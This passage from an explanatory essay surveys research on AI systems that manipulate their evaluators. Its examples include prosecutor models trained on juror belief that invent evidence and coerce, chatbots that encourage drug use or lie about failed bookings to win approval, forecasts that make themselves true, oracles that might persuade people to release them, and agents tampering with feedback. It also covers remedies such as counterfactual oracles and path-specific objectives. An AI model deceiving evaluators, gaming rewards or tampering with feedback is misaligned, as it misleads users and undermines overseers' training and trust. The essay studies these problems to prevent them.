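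*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges label answers differently when told what their scores will lead to. Three judges labeled 1,520 answers, ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful, as safe or unsafe under four versions of the instructions. Three versions added a sentence about the consequences of the scores, such as retraining for low-scoring models. On borderline answers to one set of prompts, the retraining sentence cut the share of "unsafe" labels from 38.7% to 32.7% for two judges and from 33.1% to 26.0% for the third. The judges were also more lenient on these answers when the instructions said high scorers would be released to millions of users, which ought to make a judge stricter.

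The effect was uneven. On another set of prompts, one of the judges called borderline answers unsafe as often as before or slightly more often. One judge also wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences, so a developer who read them would have seen no sign of the bias.

In all three studies, the researchers changed the judge directly. An answer would have to change the judge through its own text, which a careful judge treats as material to assess, not as instructions.

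### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the October 2026 study by Wei, Desai, Henderson and Hua, the text itself has to move the evaluator. The cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and has a list of the evidence. A larger model plays the juror and learns only what the prosecutor tells it. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror replies and reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is

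reward = belief after the third speech − starting belief

Wei and colleagues trained two prosecutor models, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion, on 1,121 cases for 100 training steps, and kept 100 other cases for testing. Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A shift of 0.86 takes the juror from 10% to 96% sure of guilt.

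An auditing model then checked the speeches for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which the study classes as aligned (acceptable) and 11 as misaligned. Human annotators who reviewed 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of its judgments. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by more than 25%. After training, nearly every case against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% against the neutral one. The prosecutors also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

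Sorting the strategies by what they act on gives a different division from the study's own:

| Strategy | What the prosecutor does | What it acts on | Class in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Invents evidence | What the juror sees of the facts | Misaligned |
| Misrepresentation | Distorts real evidence | What the juror sees of the facts | Misaligned |
| Procedural manipulation | Misstates the standard or burden of proof | The juror's standards | Misaligned |
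| Belief coercion | Dictates the probability the juror should reach | The reported number | Misaligned |
| Negative emotion appeal | Uses guilt, fear or anger | The juror's emotions | Aligned |
| Complimenting | Says pleasant things to be liked | The juror's sympathy | Aligned |
| Logical appeal | Argues from the evidence | The juror's judgment of the case | Aligned |

Fabrication gives the juror false information without changing the juror's standards. Compliments and appeals to fear can raise the score without telling the juror anything about the case, yet the study allows both. A prosecutor could therefore avoid all 11 misaligned strategies and still tamper with the juror's state of mind.

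Procedural manipulation covers lowering the standard for conviction, making the juror disprove the charge, and undermining the juror's starting belief. The juror is supposed to report a probability of guilt, which shouldn't depend on how much proof a conviction requires. Lowering the standard therefore raises the reported probability only if the juror confuses the two, whereas undermining the starting belief raises it directly. Lowering the standard can raise a mark out of 10 without any such confusion, because the woman's standard is part of what makes an answer a 6 or an 8.

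Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts to find out which strategies the reward favours. They correlated the strategies in each transcript with the juror's final belief, after subtracting what was typical of the case and of the particular prosecutor and prompt so that strong cases and skilled prosecutors wouldn't distort the comparison. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with higher belief, and training increased them the most. Logical appeal was also correlated with higher belief. Because the reward depends only on how far the belief moved, a sound inference and an invented exhibit earn the same reward if they move it equally, and training will favour whichever is easier to find and repeat.

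### What reduced the tampering

Telling the prosecutors which strategies were forbidden cut misaligned strategies by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger before any training. The effect faded as training went on. Sometimes a model showed in its reasoning that it was aware of the prohibition, then broke it in its speech. First training the models on clean speeches written by GPT-5.4-mini cut misaligned strategies more at the start, by 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger, but training for belief alone undid much of this reduction too.

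A penalty in the reward had a longer-lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found. The largest shift possible with the stubborn juror is 0.9, so three detected strategies cancel it. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller prosecutor and 55% for the larger. The penalty also limited gains in persuasiveness. The shift in belief grew by only 27% and 26%, whereas training without the penalty had more than doubled it for the larger model. Combining the list of rules, the clean speeches and the penalty gave the best trade-off, cutting misaligned strategies by 72% and 61% while the shift in belief grew by 31% and 49%.

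The penalty mainly reduced coercive strategies, which include procedural manipulation and belief coercion. Distortion of the evidence was harder to remove, perhaps partly because the models didn't always recognise their own fabrications. As training continued, they became worse at identifying fabricated claims when asked about them directly. Extra training made them almost perfect at this test, but while the reward still favoured false claims, they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

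### A model juror and a human reader

The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. A juror who accepts this has no reason to doubt an invented exhibit, so the set-up rewarded fabrication. The instructions also told the juror to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, but people often don't follow that rule.

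Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built the Old Bailey dataset partly to study such departures. One of the models they use, from the economist David Grether, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule. For guilt and innocence it comes to

odds of guilt afterwards = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. Take a juror who starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and evidence that is 20 times likelier under guilt. By Bayes' rule the juror ends at 69%. With α at 0.5, the juror partly neglects the starting presumption of innocence and ends at 87%. With β at 0.5, the juror underreacts to the evidence and ends at 33%. The formula also gives a precise meaning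 to tampering with a juror's state, because a speech that lowers α raises the belief without adding any evidence.

Cheng and colleagues found that large language models roughly follow Bayes' rule by default, with some predictable deviations, and can imitate other patterns when prompted. Small models trained against a variety of simulated decision-makers shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the target was GPT-5-mini.

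The shift of 0.86 was therefore measured on only one sort of juror, a model instructed to be rational. Real readers might distrust an exhibit that nobody else has mentioned, but they might also be easier to flatter or frighten. Wei and colleagues list the simulated juror as a limitation, along with the small size of the prosecutor models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

### What evaluators believe about the author

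Experiments with people give better evidence on trust. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people a set of news comments, half of which contained logical fallacies, and varied the authorship label between groups. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 3.35 when labelled as human-written. The labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments. People who thought they were reading human work, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which fits the idea that trust reduces checking.

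The labels had little effect on three language models that rated the same comments, but other studies found that labels sway model judges. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and models chose between passages for their literary style. People chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% of the time when they were swapped, and the models also showed a bias. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated text 8 to 10 percentage points more informative when a false label named them as its author. The tasks may explain the difference, because a judge can find a fallacy in the text, while style and informativeness leave more room for other influences. An answer could exploit these biases by including a label, such as a claim that a human analyst wrote it.

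Checking doesn't necessarily undo misplaced trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when it was right. They answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but this brought no overall improvement.

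Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. They had in effect put the burden of proof on the objections, although the answers contained no request to do so. The woman could do the same when she looks things up between Monday and Friday. Trusting a system that is usually right is reasonable, but if she gives a 9 to every answer she fails to refute, right and wrong answers get the same mark and training can't favour the right ones. The participants were not experts, and their trust came from the briefing and the general reputation of such models. Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or easier questions.

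### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and gave its single reply a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to do so within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the change.

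The repairs sometimes backfired. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users that the booking had worked. Filtering the training data with a second model stopped the lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues point out that hired annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them. The woman with the savings is more exposed than an annotator, because the model can learn from her question that she has money in the bank and is worried about it.

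Later studies with real people have found a milder and less consistent preference for sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated answers that flattered or agreed with them about 9% higher in quality, and trusted the model more afterwards. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one with no special instructions, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a test of whether a model keeps to the truth when a user pushes back, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Nearly 400 participants then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the four. They rated the accuracy-first version the least respectful and satisfying, but rated the sycophantic versions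 no higher than the default.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), readers rated neutral or affirming answers above both critical and sycophantic ones. They seem to penalise disagreement more reliably than they reward flattery. If so, training on their ratings would push a model towards agreeableness that they don't notice. The experiments don't isolate the effect of a reader's mood, because she may also rate an answer higher if she thinks it is correct for matching what she already believes. They also don't separate an answer's content from its style, which affects scores independently.

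Data from real use are consistent with the 2024 simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those where users appeared to have acted on a false belief. The thumbs-up rate was well below average where users had sent a message or made a choice they later regretted, so ratings reflected the harm only when the user had noticed it. Users chose whether to rate, and each rating covered a whole conversation and did not compare alternative responses.

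The score that trains an assistant usually comes from a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer, rather than directly from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a standard preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of distortion. They generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and let the model pick the best. Stronger selection did not much change the share of distorting responses. At least on these prompts, the preference model did not favor distortion as strongly as the raw ratings did, but it did not discourage it either.

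## Answers that make themselves true

An answer on the world route comes true because people act on it. For example, a warning about the woman's bank can set off withdrawals that put the bank in trouble. She can then look up accurate figures, apply her usual standards and give the answer a 9. Her scoring is sound, but the model earned its 9 partly by causing the trouble.

The problem is older than AI. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecast can influence events and still match them. Researchers now call forecasts that influence events "performative".

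### One company, two answers

Suppose somebody asks a system whether a company will survive the year. The system can answer only "it will survive" or "it will fail", and it scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If nobody reads the answer, the company survives with probability 0.6. If the developer publishes "it will survive", lenders become a little less cautious and the probability of survival rises to 0.65. If the developer publishes "it will fail", lenders and suppliers pull out and the company fails with probability 0.9.

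| Answer | Average score if nobody reads it | Average score if the developer publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| "It will survive" | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| "It will fail" | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A developer who publishes answers and then scores them will train the system to say "it will fail", because that forecast comes true with probability 0.9 once published, compared with 0.65 for "it will survive". Publishing "it will fail" cuts the company's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.1, but anyone who judged the system by accuracy alone would prefer it to one that said "it will survive". A developer who scored unread answers would train the system to say "it will survive", because that forecast would come true with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "it will fail".

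The swap test for incentives confirms that the system gains by influencing the company. If the published answer is still "it will fail" but the company fares as it would have if the answer had been "it will survive", the average score drops from 0.9 to 0.35.

The same kind of scoring discourages useful warnings. Suppose a plant will flood with probability 0.8 if its engineers hear nothing, and with probability 0.1 if they read a warning. A published warning that the plant will flood would then be wrong nine times out of ten, even though it makes a flood much less likely.

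### Why asking for probabilities does not help

The system could report a probability instead of a yes or no. Forecasters often receive payment by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which they do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. One example is the quadratic rule. If a forecaster reports p for an event whose real chance is q, the average score is

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)²

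When an event's probability q is fixed, the expected score is highest if the AI reports p = q. But if the report influences the event, q changes with p, and reporting p = q may no longer give the highest expected score.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes

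q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the chance of a run that results from publishing them. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. Under the quadratic rule, reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.82 on average, so the rule gives no reason to prefer 0.1, which leaves the bank fairly safe. A report of 0.6 scores only 0.52, because the outcome is harder to predict. The highest-scoring report is p = 1, which averages 0.892. It overstates the danger, since the chance of a run is then 0.946, and it also makes a run more likely than any other report would.

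Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. If a forecast has only limited influence on a yes-or-no event, designers can build a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring report as close to a fixed point as they like, but they can't do this for events with more than two outcomes.

Retraining sometimes leads to a fixed point, for example when a developer repeatedly fits each new report to the outcomes that followed the previous one. But in the bank example, the first report determines which fixed point it reaches. Reports that start at 0.55 fall to 0.1, while reports that start at 0.65 rise to 0.9. The forecaster ends up accurate in both cases, but one of them ends in a bank run.

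Penalties for misreporting help only partly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecast that pulls an event's probability part of the way towards itself. Suppose the probability would be 0.8 without the forecast, and the forecast pulls it a quarter of the way. Under a quadratic rule, the best report is 0.95. If an audit adds a penalty of half the squared distance between the report and 0.8, the best report falls to 0.875. A larger penalty brings it closer to 0.8, but no finite penalty makes it exactly 0.8. A fixed reward combined with an audit would, because the forecaster's reward would no longer depend on the outcome. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that the audit requires some way to find out the true probability.

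Another option is to ask a conditional question, such as how likely the company is to survive given that its lenders renew their loans. If the forecast affects the company only through its lenders, publishing it doesn't change this conditional probability, so a correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves a general form of this, but also shows that ordinary proper scoring rules still usually fail to elicit the correct forecast. For example, a forecaster can score better by pushing lenders towards whichever choice makes the company's fate easier to predict.

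### An oracle that earns nothing when people read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to close the world route. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assumed the worst about it: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

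1. Somebody asks a question that a machine can check later, such as whether the company will survive the year.
2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing what will happen to it.
3. A random draw selects one of two modes, usually read mode.
4. In read mode, the oracle's reward is zero whatever it said. The operators shut it down and then read the answer.
5. In reward mode, nobody ever reads the answer. A machine stores it, waits for the outcome, compares the two and gives the oracle its score.

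If reward mode comes up 5% of the time, "it will survive" earns 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 on average, and "it will fail" earns 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The oracle does best by saying "it will survive", even though people read 19 of every 20 answers. For a numerical question with a proper scoring rule, its best answer is the expected value of the quantity in a world where nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because it earns nothing when they read its answer.

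Everitt and colleagues describe the two modes with causal influence diagrams. The world route needs an arrow from the answer to the facts and another from the facts to the score. In read mode the score is always zero, which removes the arrow from the facts to the score, so the system can influence the world but has no incentive to. In reward mode nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the facts, so the system cannot influence the world even though it has an incentive to.

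A single diagram of both modes would hide this. It would contain both arrows, so the path test would find a possible incentive to influence the facts, even though no run uses both arrows. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the world twice, once with the answer read and once with it unread, and connecting the score only to the unread copy.

### What the counterfactual oracle gives up

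The oracle describes what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can differ a lot from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but its published predictions were always off. A company that would have made 6 got a prediction of 6 and then made 7.8. A system that learned from published predictions could have announced 10.5 and been exactly right.

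This gap is an advantage for warnings. A counterfactual oracle would warn of the flood because the plant would probably flood if nobody heard the warning, and its score doesn't drop when the engineers prevent the flood. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the similar point that people who ask about future risks want answers that make themselves false.

Another limit is that people must not get the answer elsewhere during reward mode. Suppose that when the oracle's screen is blank, lenders consult a rival system that learned from published answers. The rival answers "it will fail", and the company fails with probability 0.9. The oracle's best answer in reward mode is then also "it will fail". It can't distinguish the two modes, so it gives the same answer when people are reading, and the company suffers even though the oracle gains nothing by causing the harm. If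 the rival is also a counterfactual oracle, the problem is milder but remains, because the first oracle is predicting a world in which people may have read the rival's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out putting the same question to a second oracle after a blank. They can follow this rule themselves, but they can't impose it on a whole market of lenders with access to many AI systems.

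Reward mode also has drawbacks. Users get no answer when it is on, and the system learns only on those occasions. The checking machine must be secure against manipulation, and people must still do whatever makes the answer checkable. For example, if they ask whether a treatment works, they have to test it even though the screen is blank.

Holtman offers a version in which users always see the answer. The system learns a model of the real world and then builds a second model in which people always see a blank screen. This blank serves as a default answer, and its effects on the world replace those of the real answer. The system chooses the answer that would best predict events in the second model and shows it to real users. However, it must predict how people react to blank screens, which never occur in its records. Occasionally showing real blanks would provide evidence, as would past answers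 to unrelated questions, because those told people as little about the current question as a blank would.

### Questions that only a reader can judge

Reward mode needs an answer key, a fact that a machine can compare with the answer. For example, the key could be whether the woman's bank is still open on Friday. It can't be whether the answer explained the bank's accounts soundly or helped her understand them, because she has to read the answer to judge these things, and nobody reads it in reward mode.

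Everitt and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for questions whose outcome arrives too late. If somebody asks how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years, the developer could follow the advice and score it a century later, but that is too slow for training, and bad advice would do great harm in the meantime. They point to debate, in which two systems argue for rival proposals and a person rewards the more convincing one. Debate can help the person find flaws, but the score still depends on what the person comes to believe.

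The developer could at least limit who reads the answer before it is scored. A hired reader with no money in the bank could score it privately on Monday, before any depositor sees it. This would largely close the world route, by which the answer affects the bank's condition. But the reader couldn't take Friday's events into account, and the routes through the reader would stay open, since the answer could still play on the reader's sympathies or supply false figures.

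Restricting which answers an AI can give does less to prevent self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. The list protects readers from long, manipulative text. But people read the answer before they score it, so the oracle can still score well by choosing an answer that comes true because people read it. In the company example, the system had only two permitted answers, and one of them ruined the company. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this design only for questions whose best answer stays the same once people have read it, which excludes the company question.

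### A predictor with no stake in its effects

The incentive disappears if training never uses facts that the system's answers have influenced. Ordinary supervised learning often has this property. For example, if people label photographs before a system sees them, its answers can't change the labels. After release, a system trained this way will keep answering as if its answers had no influence, even if they do.

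In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to build a very capable general predictor on this principle. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, announced the work on July 2, 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The predictor would take a statement and some context and return a probability. It would learn from a fixed dataset that separates established facts from claims. For example, the dataset would record that a bank's chairman said on a certain date that its reserves were sound, not that they were sound. The predictor would have to estimate how likely that claim is to be true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and the data.

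Bengio and colleagues call training "consequence-invariant" when it doesn't reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor for the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This also forbids developers from releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that would favour a forecaster whose prediction of failure helps cause the failure. The predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing them. Developers may also add later events to the data for a new training run, since this doesn't reward the old predictor for having caused those events.

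The formal definition of consequence invariance uses relabelings that swap possible futures without changing the past or any initial probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabeling, it treats a predictor and its relabeled counterpart in the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right at a time. Any published forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right makes itself true. A predictor could therefore steer the point towards position 5 by forecasting that rightward steps are more likely below 5 and leftward steps are more likely above it, and every forecast would be accurate. Swapping left and right turns this into steering towards −5. A consequence-invariant predictor must stay the same after the swap, so it can't steer towards either position.

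The protection has gaps. Steering towards 0 looks the same after the swap, so the definition permits it. Relabeling also has no effect where the past already determines what will happen. And a requirement on training does not guarantee that every trained predictor is invariant, since imperfect predictors make lopsided errors.

Even when a predictor has no incentive to steer events, there may be several forecasts that would each come true if published. Ordinary code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, chooses among them. The choice still affects events, but it follows explicit rules that people can audit. In the newspaper's bank example, the scaffold could publish 0.1 instead of 0.9 because a bank run would do harm. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can pick the one with the smallest mismatch. As a guardrail, the predictor also estimates how much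 a given answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. They then prove that, at every step of training,

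probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

To define R, they group possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

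The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But the errors might not be independent, since one mistaken belief about what distress looks like could produce thousands of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper presents the figure only as an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal favouring the dangerous predictors. In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the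 claim that R is small, but a search that found none would not establish it.

The wider safety case also requires that the dataset and starting assumptions be neutral, and that the ideal predictor be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. This last condition could fail, because many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to serious harm. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not report a trained one.

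The argument about coordinated errors doesn't fit the company example, where one published answer is enough to do the damage. Protection there has to come from the lack of incentive and the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, misuse by people, adversarial questions, deliberately skewed data, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence carries risks need separate analysis. The company could be such a case, because lenders may take silence as bad news if the system normally answers questions about companies.

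## Rewarding some routes and ignoring others

The counterfactual oracle can't close the world route without also closing the merit route. The woman's developer wants to exclude only the answer's effect on her mood and still count its effect on her judgment. The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022 is a general way to do this, and several of the remedies for tampering are versions of it.

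### Variables that are hard to reward

The method first marks some variables as delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberately influencing it can easily do harm.

They give five reasons why a variable might be subtle. Ranking its values may be impossible or unethical, as with people's political views. A ranking may exist, but designers can't be trusted to write it down. A good reward may be unenforceable, because the variable is the scoring program and an altered program might not punish the alteration. The law may forbid the reward, since a system rewarded when a bank's share price moves could be manipulating the market. Or designers may choose not to take a position on the variable, much as judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

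In the bank case, the scoring program is subtle for the third reason, and the woman's state of mind is subtle for the first two. To reward the right amount of leniency, a developer would need to know how lenient a person should be just after learning that her savings may be at risk. With a path-specific objective, the developer only has to make sure that the model gains nothing by changing her leniency.

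### Two answers scored two ways

Suppose the woman's mark is a simple sum:

score = merit judgment + leniency

The model can write a careful answer, or a weaker one that ends with a plea for her sympathy.

| Answer | Merit judgment | Leniency | Ordinary score | Score with leniency held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Weaker, with a plea | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Training on the ordinary score favours the plea, which scores 8 to the careful answer's 7. Suppose the developer instead asks what each answer would have scored if the rater's leniency had been the same as after some default answer, such as a bare list of the bank's published figures. If her leniency would then have been 0, the careful answer scores 7 and the plea scores 5.

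In general, for a single answer,

path-specific score of a = E[S(a, Z(ā))]

Here a is the model's answer, ā is the default answer, and Z is the delicate variable. Z(ā) is the value Z would have taken after the default answer. S(a, Z(ā)) is the score when the answer is a but Z has that value, and E is the average over everything left to chance.

Computing this takes two passes through a causal model. In the first, the developer puts in the default answer and records only the resulting value of Z. In the second, the developer puts in the real answer, overwrites Z with the recorded value and lets every other variable respond as usual. The full version for agents that take many actions also fixes a policy for the later actions. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus the default answer's score, but the default answer's score is the same whatever the model writes, so leaving it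 out doesn't change which answer scores highest.

The swap test for incentives gives different results for the two scores. Under the ordinary score, the best answer is the plea, which gets 8. If we give the woman the leniency she would have had after the careful answer, the plea gets 5, so the model has an incentive to influence her leniency. The path-specific score uses Z(ā) whatever the model writes, so the swap makes no difference and the model has no such incentive.

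The diagram gives the same result. Filling in Z from the default amounts to deleting every arrow into her state from the answer or from anything the answer affects. No directed path then runs from the answer through her state to the score, so the path test rules out the incentive. This also covers the route on which her state changes her judgment, since her judgment now depends on the filled-in state.

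The developer has deleted these arrows only in the calculation. The plea still makes the real woman more lenient, she still gives the answer an 8, and the developer must somehow work out that 3 of those points came from leniency. This is easy in a simulation, but with real people the developer must draw the right diagram, observe something as private as a mood, and estimate the score she would have given without the plea. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge all three difficulties and add that deciding which variables are delicate is a moral choice. They also note that, beyond a single time-step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, because some variables, called recanting witnesses, lie where counted and excluded routes split.

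### Choosing the default

The formula accepts any default answer, but a bad choice can spoil the training. The value that the developer fills in must not depend on the model's actual answer or on anything that the answer affects, or the incentive comes back. Farquhar and colleagues also want it not to depend on the model's current policy, because the standard proofs that training converges would otherwise no longer apply. They suggest three ways to choose it:

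| Default | What the developer fills in | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The value that would follow from a trusted way of acting | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | The value given by a rule for how the variable usually changes | Knowledge of how it changes by itself |
| Fixed state | The value that the variable had beforehand | A record of that value, and little change since |

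They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. For the woman's mood, a fixed state would be her mood on Monday, before she read anything. If a newspaper report about the bank frightens her on Wednesday, the fixed state scores the answer as if she were still calm. A policy baseline would include the fright, because she would also have read the newspaper after a plain answer.

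In the two-answer example, the default doesn't change which answer wins. If something had made her 2 points more generous whatever the model wrote, the scores would be 9 and 7, and the careful answer would still win. But other parts of her state can affect some answers more than others. Suppose the delicate variable is her trust in the system, which determines whether she checks the sources. A careful answer gets 7 either way, while a sloppy answer gets 8 if she doesn't check and 4 if she does. The sloppy answer therefore wins if the default is a trusting reader and loses if it is a sceptical one. Neither default gives the model a reason to increase her trust, but the trusting one trains it to exploit the trust she already has.

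### Feedback on an answer that nobody used

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing a delicate variable and a default. The least obvious example is decoupled approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) for agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and receives feedback only on the other.

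In the spreadsheet version of the bank case, the model would write two answers to the woman's question. The developer would paste the first answer into the spreadsheet, where any formula in it would run. The woman would mark the second, and the spreadsheet would process her mark.

Suppose an honest answer deserves an approval of 2 and a tampering answer deserves 0, but the tampering answer adds 10 to whatever number the spreadsheet processes next. If the model gets feedback on the answer that the developer pasted, tampering earns 10 and honesty earns 2. Now suppose the developer separates the two, and the model tampers with probability p. The marked answer then gets an average bonus of 10p whether or not it is itself a tampering answer:

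average feedback on an honest answer = 2 + 10p

average feedback on a tampering answer = 0 + 10p

Honesty is ahead by 2 for every value of p. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for a common training method, in which each update makes an answer more likely in proportion to its feedback. A bonus that doesn't depend on the answer pushes every answer up equally. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel out on average, and the expected update is the same as if nobody had tampered.

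In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the delicate variable is the machinery that produces the feedback, and the default is a second sample from the model's own policy. This default departs from Farquhar and colleagues' advice that it should not depend on the current policy, but Uesato and colleagues have their own proofs of convergence.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples over many steps. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the feedback, so an agent can corrupt it by pushing a block. The researchers penalized agents for this in only one comparison.

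| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably comes from accidental contact. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A version of decoupled approval built on another learning algorithm tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% when the feedback concerned the action taken. The approval signal came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how people's approval would work.

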